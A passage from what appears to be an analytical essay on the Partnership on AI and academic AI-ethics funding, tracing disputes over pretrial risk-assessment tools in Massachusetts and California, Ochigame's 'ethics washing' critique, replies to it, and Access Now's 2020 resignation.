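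They accepted that the tools "may have a place in the criminal justice system" and might sometimes do better than existing practice. But they objected that the bill had only one sentence on bias and very little on how a tool would work in a courtroom. They wanted regular checks of predictions against results, with error rates for each race and gender. They also wanted separate scores for separate risks, because a defendant who may miss a hearing through mental illness poses a different risk from one who may commit a violent crime. They pointed out that deciding which scores count as "high risk" is a policy decision, not a mathematical one.

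The second letter, *Follow-up Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*, was firmer. Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues advised against any mandate, partly because courts might find it hard to give up a tool once they had adopted it. They sent the letter while negotiators from the two houses were reconciling their bills, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Staffers Join Letter to MA Legislators* (2018).

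Five of the signatories, again including Ito and Zittrain, raised a deeper objection in *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017). They argued that the debate about bias and accuracy overlooked the tools' purpose, which could be wrong even if a tool was accurate and unbiased. Most tools use regression, a statistical method that finds which facts about people are associated with later offending but doesn't show what causes it. The resulting score can give a judge a reason not to release someone, but it gives little guidance on how to make that person less likely to offend, and jail can make things worse by weakening family ties and job prospects. The five proposed using machine learning to look for possible causes of crime, which researchers would then examine in a causal model.

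### The Partnership's statement on California

California's bill, S.B. 10, replaced cash bail with algorithmic assessment. Every county would have to classify each arrested person as low, medium or high risk. The Judicial Council of California's *Criminal Procedure* (2018) set out draft rules for the courts and invited comments until 14 December 2018.

Rodrigo Ochigame, then a graduate student researcher in Ito's AI ethics group at the Media Lab, described what happened next in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a collective statement to the Council. Ochigame and three colleagues objected. One colleague wrote to Ito and others that the draft seemed to "validate the use of RA" (risk assessment) by treating its faults as technical problems that better data could fix. Another complained that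 the ACLU, MIT and other non-profits gave the Partnership legitimacy but had no power in it. Saying they had no power was an overstatement, since half the directors came from outside business, but ordinary partners could not dictate what the staff published.

The four urged Ito to leave the Partnership on AI. Ochigame also wanted a public statement and a rival alliance of academic and non-profit organisations. Ito shared some of their concern. In a message to David Siegel, a hedge fund chairman and member of MIT's governing corporation, he wrote of the Partnership that "they water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that work badly. But the Media Lab stayed in the Partnership.

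Other partners wrote to the Council in their own names. AI Now signed Upturn's *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018) with civil rights groups and a New York University law centre. Koepke writes in *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* that the coalition thought the rules needed significant changes to be constitutionally defensible. Its members argued that a court can learn from a score only that a defendant resembles a riskier group of people, and must still ask whether detaining that person is the only way to protect the public or secure a return to court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) also asked for meaningful restrictions.

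AI Now and EFF both belonged to the Partnership and received money from the Fund, yet both asked for tighter rules. Their submissions suggest that an organization could stay in the Partnership and disagree with it in public, an option Ochigame's account doesn't mention.

### How far the Partnership moved

Ochigame quotes colleagues' reactions to the draft but very little of the draft itself, so it is hard to tell how much the staff changed. The staff did add a sentence saying that many experts thought no one could justly be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession". That sentence and the list of requirements Ochigame criticises both appear almost word for word in the Partnership on AI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), the press release for its April report. The "final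 version" in the article may therefore be the press release rather than a separate text sent to California.

The Partnership on AI's 2019 *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* went further than that one sentence. It offers jurisdictions the option of no longer using the tools in detention decisions until someone has shown that the problems are solved. It adds that this need not slow reform, because advocacy groups had proposed alternatives to both cash bail and algorithms. It also notes that a tool may do better than judges working under the present system and still be worse than some other reform. The experts consulted widely preferred to compare the tools with other reforms. This answers much of the complaint that the Partnership saw only a technical problem.

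But the writers also offer a second option, which is to improve the tools with better data, new statistical methods and independent review. They think it might be reasonable to use the tools to release more people automatically, but not to detain anyone. The Partnership thus met the Media Lab group's objection to the tools then in use, but the group had already rejected the idea that technical adjustments could make them fair.

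People on both sides of the debate welcomed the result. Logan Koepke of Upturn, which had led the coalition's submission to California, said in the press release that no American jurisdiction he knew of came close to meeting the requirements. Four days after publication, Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that had helped to develop and spread the tools, endorsed the same list. *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) agrees with the principles and defends "validated, evidence-based risk assessments". This partly supports the worry about legitimation, since a promoter of the tools could accept all ten requirements and continue as before.

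Two of Berkman Klein's directors soon took a harder line than the Partnership. In July 2019 Zittrain and Martha Minow joined 25 other researchers in stating that the tools' problems "cannot be resolved with technical fixes" and recommending other reforms. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) published the statement, which also went to officials in California, Los Angeles and Missouri. Ochigame's group had pressed a similar position on Ito seven months earlier. Zittrain had moved a long way from the 2017 letter while Berkman Klein was a partner. Whatever effect membership had on the Partnership's reputation, it did not keep the center's leaders from criticising the tools.

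### Ochigame's wider argument

Ochigame used the California episode to support a much broader claim, that companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid laws restricting their products. Ochigame distinguishes three ways a government can respond to a controversial technology. It can leave companies to follow voluntary principles, pass moderate rules that require technical adjustments but do little harm to profits, or severely restrict or ban the technology. Ochigame argues that companies support the first two and oppose the third. For example, four cities passed strict bans on facial recognition in 2019, while Microsoft lobbied for milder legislation that would require tests for bias. Large companies may even prefer mild rules to none, because they can more easily afford the specialists needed to comply.

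In 2018 the public learned of Facebook's data breach, Google's work for the Pentagon and Amazon's sale of facial recognition to police, among other controversies. That same year, Microsoft, Facebook, Google and IBM published ethical principles, recommended practices or tools for detecting bias. A company that can describe a problem as bias can offer to correct the bias and keep selling the product.

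Academics then made this approach respectable. Ochigame notes that the Fund's first director had led Google's public policy work on AI, and that the Fund sponsored a conference on fairness alongside Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The article includes Data & Society and AI Now because each had a founder at Microsoft and received industry money. Ochigame concludes that, whatever individuals intended, most of the well-funded work on ethical AI suited the companies' agenda, though some of it was "useful and nuanced".

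Some of the article's better evidence comes from an interview with Cynthia Dwork, the lead author of a 2012 Microsoft paper that helped found the study of algorithmic fairness. Dwork had long worried about discriminatory advertising. By Ochigame's account of the interview, Microsoft's managers encouraged the research because they wanted an advertising service "free of regulatory problems". That commercial motive did not determine Dwork's later opinions, and in 2017, by then at Harvard, she signed the letter urging Massachusetts not to rush.

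### Weighing the argument

Ochigame witnessed some of these events and quotes emails to document others. In January 2019 Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing". Neither replied to requests for comment. The exchange is good evidence that two well-placed people were disappointed, but weaker evidence of a strategy, because Ito said that Suleyman had meant the Partnership to be more substantive and that it was "just taking the trajectory that these things take". Ochigame also had a stake in the dispute as a volunteer for Critical Resistance, a prison abolition group that opposed the tools, and says so in the article.

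None of this testimony is about Berkman Klein. Ochigame, who worked at MIT, names the center once, as the Fund's other anchor institution, and cites no email or meeting involving its staff. The two institutions shared a programme and published together, so similar pressures may have existed at Harvard, but the article gives no evidence of them.

The case against Data & Society and AI Now rests on who founded them and who paid them. Shared funding is a reason to examine an institute's conclusions, but it can't establish what they were, and AI Now plainly wasn't asking for voluntary ethics in its submission to California. The Fund also paid the ACLU to work on the misuse of face surveillance. According to Etulain and colleagues, grantees linked their work to policy changes that included a ban on the technology in Massachusetts, which is the kind of law Ochigame wants. These links were the grantees'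 own claims, and advocacy groups received only a small part of the Fund's money. A few such cases don't refute Ochigame's claim about most well-funded research, though Ochigame offers no count of projects to support it.

The Intercept is an odd example of the same point. Pierre Omidyar funds it, and his philanthropy was also one of the Fund's two largest donors. The Intercept disclosed this in the article and published the attack anyway.

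Ochigame wrote the article after Ito resigned from the Media Lab in 2019 over money from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had pleaded guilty to a child prostitution charge. Ito had accepted the money for the lab and for private venture funds, but Ochigame does not allege that any of it reached the Fund. The lab's two annual grants covered 2017 and 2018, before the scandal became public, so the scandal does not explain why Berkman Klein received a third year of funding and the lab did not. Ito's resignation removed the person who had most closely connected the two anchors. Ito also gave up a seat on the board of the Knight Foundation, one of the Fund's donors, and a visiting professorship at Harvard Law School.

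### A Berkman Klein director's criticism

Yochai Benkler, one of the center's directors, made a related argument in *Nature* seven months before Ochigame's article and nine months after Berkman Klein joined the Partnership. In *Don’t let industry write the rules for AI*, Benkler (2019) accused technology companies of campaigning to bend research and regulation for their benefit. His examples included a research programme on fairness that Amazon was running with the US National Science Foundation, and Facebook's $7.5 million for an ethics centre in Munich.

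Another example was the European Commission's ethics guidelines, which an academic member of the expert group behind them called "ethics washing". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the same charge that spring. According to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he believed that companies were funding academic work to create an illusion of action and so stall real regulation.

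In extracts that the Berkman Klein Center posted on its website, Benkler calls companies' input "essential" but says they can't keep the power to frame research on their own effects. He says organisations working to make AI fair "must be publicly funded, subject to peer review and transparent to civil society". The Partnership, with its corporate funding and unnamed contributors, fell well short of this. Berkman Klein's own AI programme didn't meet the public funding requirement either, since private donors had paid for much of it.

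When the center joined the Partnership, it promised to study how universities could act as a countervailing force. Benkler gave that role to government, which he called "an indispensable counterweight to industry power" in a comment to *Wired* that the center also posted. His article is one director's opinion, not the center's policy, and it appeared too early to be a response to Ochigame. But the center publicised it, which is some evidence that it was not trying to protect its corporate partners.

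### Replies to the charge

Ochigame accepted part of Zittrain's case for the Fund as a counterweight to industry. In urging Ito to leave the Partnership, Ochigame argued that tens of millions of dollars from foundations and individual donors ought to be enough to let the lab take "a bold position". On that view, the Fund gave the lab some independence, but the lab failed to use it. Zittrain and Minow did use their independence on the issue of pretrial tools. Their example supports the counterweight argument on that one issue, but it is little evidence about the rest of what the Fund paid for.

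In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) agrees that companies have used the word "ethics" to support self-regulation and weak government. But she thinks critics make a similar mistake when they treat ethics as nothing more than a performance. In her view, moral philosophy is a way of examining competing policies that doesn't commit anyone to self-regulation, and a philosopher can use it to argue for a ban.

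This is a fair answer to people who dismiss the whole subject, but a weaker one to Ochigame, who complained that talk of ethics had replaced enforceable limits. *Interventions over Predictions* illustrates Bietti's point well. It made an ethical argument about the purpose of punishment and prediction, and some of its authors went on to oppose the tools.

The dispute has continued in academic work. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) reprinted Ochigame's article in the scholarly collection *Economies of Virtue*. Edward Harcourt (2026), the interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argued in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that exposing superficial ethical labels is not enough, because criticism of AI can also hide people's own responsibility for the values that AI systems embody. His argument doesn't clear the companies or weaken Ochigame's evidence about the Partnership.

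### Access Now leaves the Partnership

In October 2020 Access Now resigned from the Partnership in a public letter, as Ochigame had wanted the Media Lab to do. It had joined about a year earlier with reservations, writing at the time that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding safeguards. On resigning, Access Now said that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership, and that it had not found that the Partnership changed the attitude of member companies or led them to consult civil society systematically.

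The letter is polite, and much of it is about the two organisations' different aims. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and bans on some technologies, including facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. The Partnership's members disagreed so widely that its publications were of little use to an organisation with such firm positions. The Partnership was unlikely to call for a ban because it looked for common ground between members such as Amazon and the ACLU.

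Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She told VentureBeat (2020) that some corporate members had already made "incremental choices" because they took part. Her examples included Facebook and Microsoft joining a challenge to detect deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings. Joining a technical challenge is a much smaller step than giving up a profitable product. She also said the Partnership's work on fairness had influenced companies, but she would not name them, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

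The Partnership had published an educational resource on facial recognition but taken no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Lyons said that it decided case by case where it could have the most effect. A year earlier, Ochigame had suggested a less flattering explanation, that the Partnership was free to criticise pretrial tools because none of its major companies sold them, whereas Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon all worked in facial recognition. The Partnership's record on the two technologies fits Ochigame's explanation, but it also fits Lyons's, because an organisation whose members include both sellers of a technology and campaigners against it would have trouble agreeing on a position even without pressure from companies.
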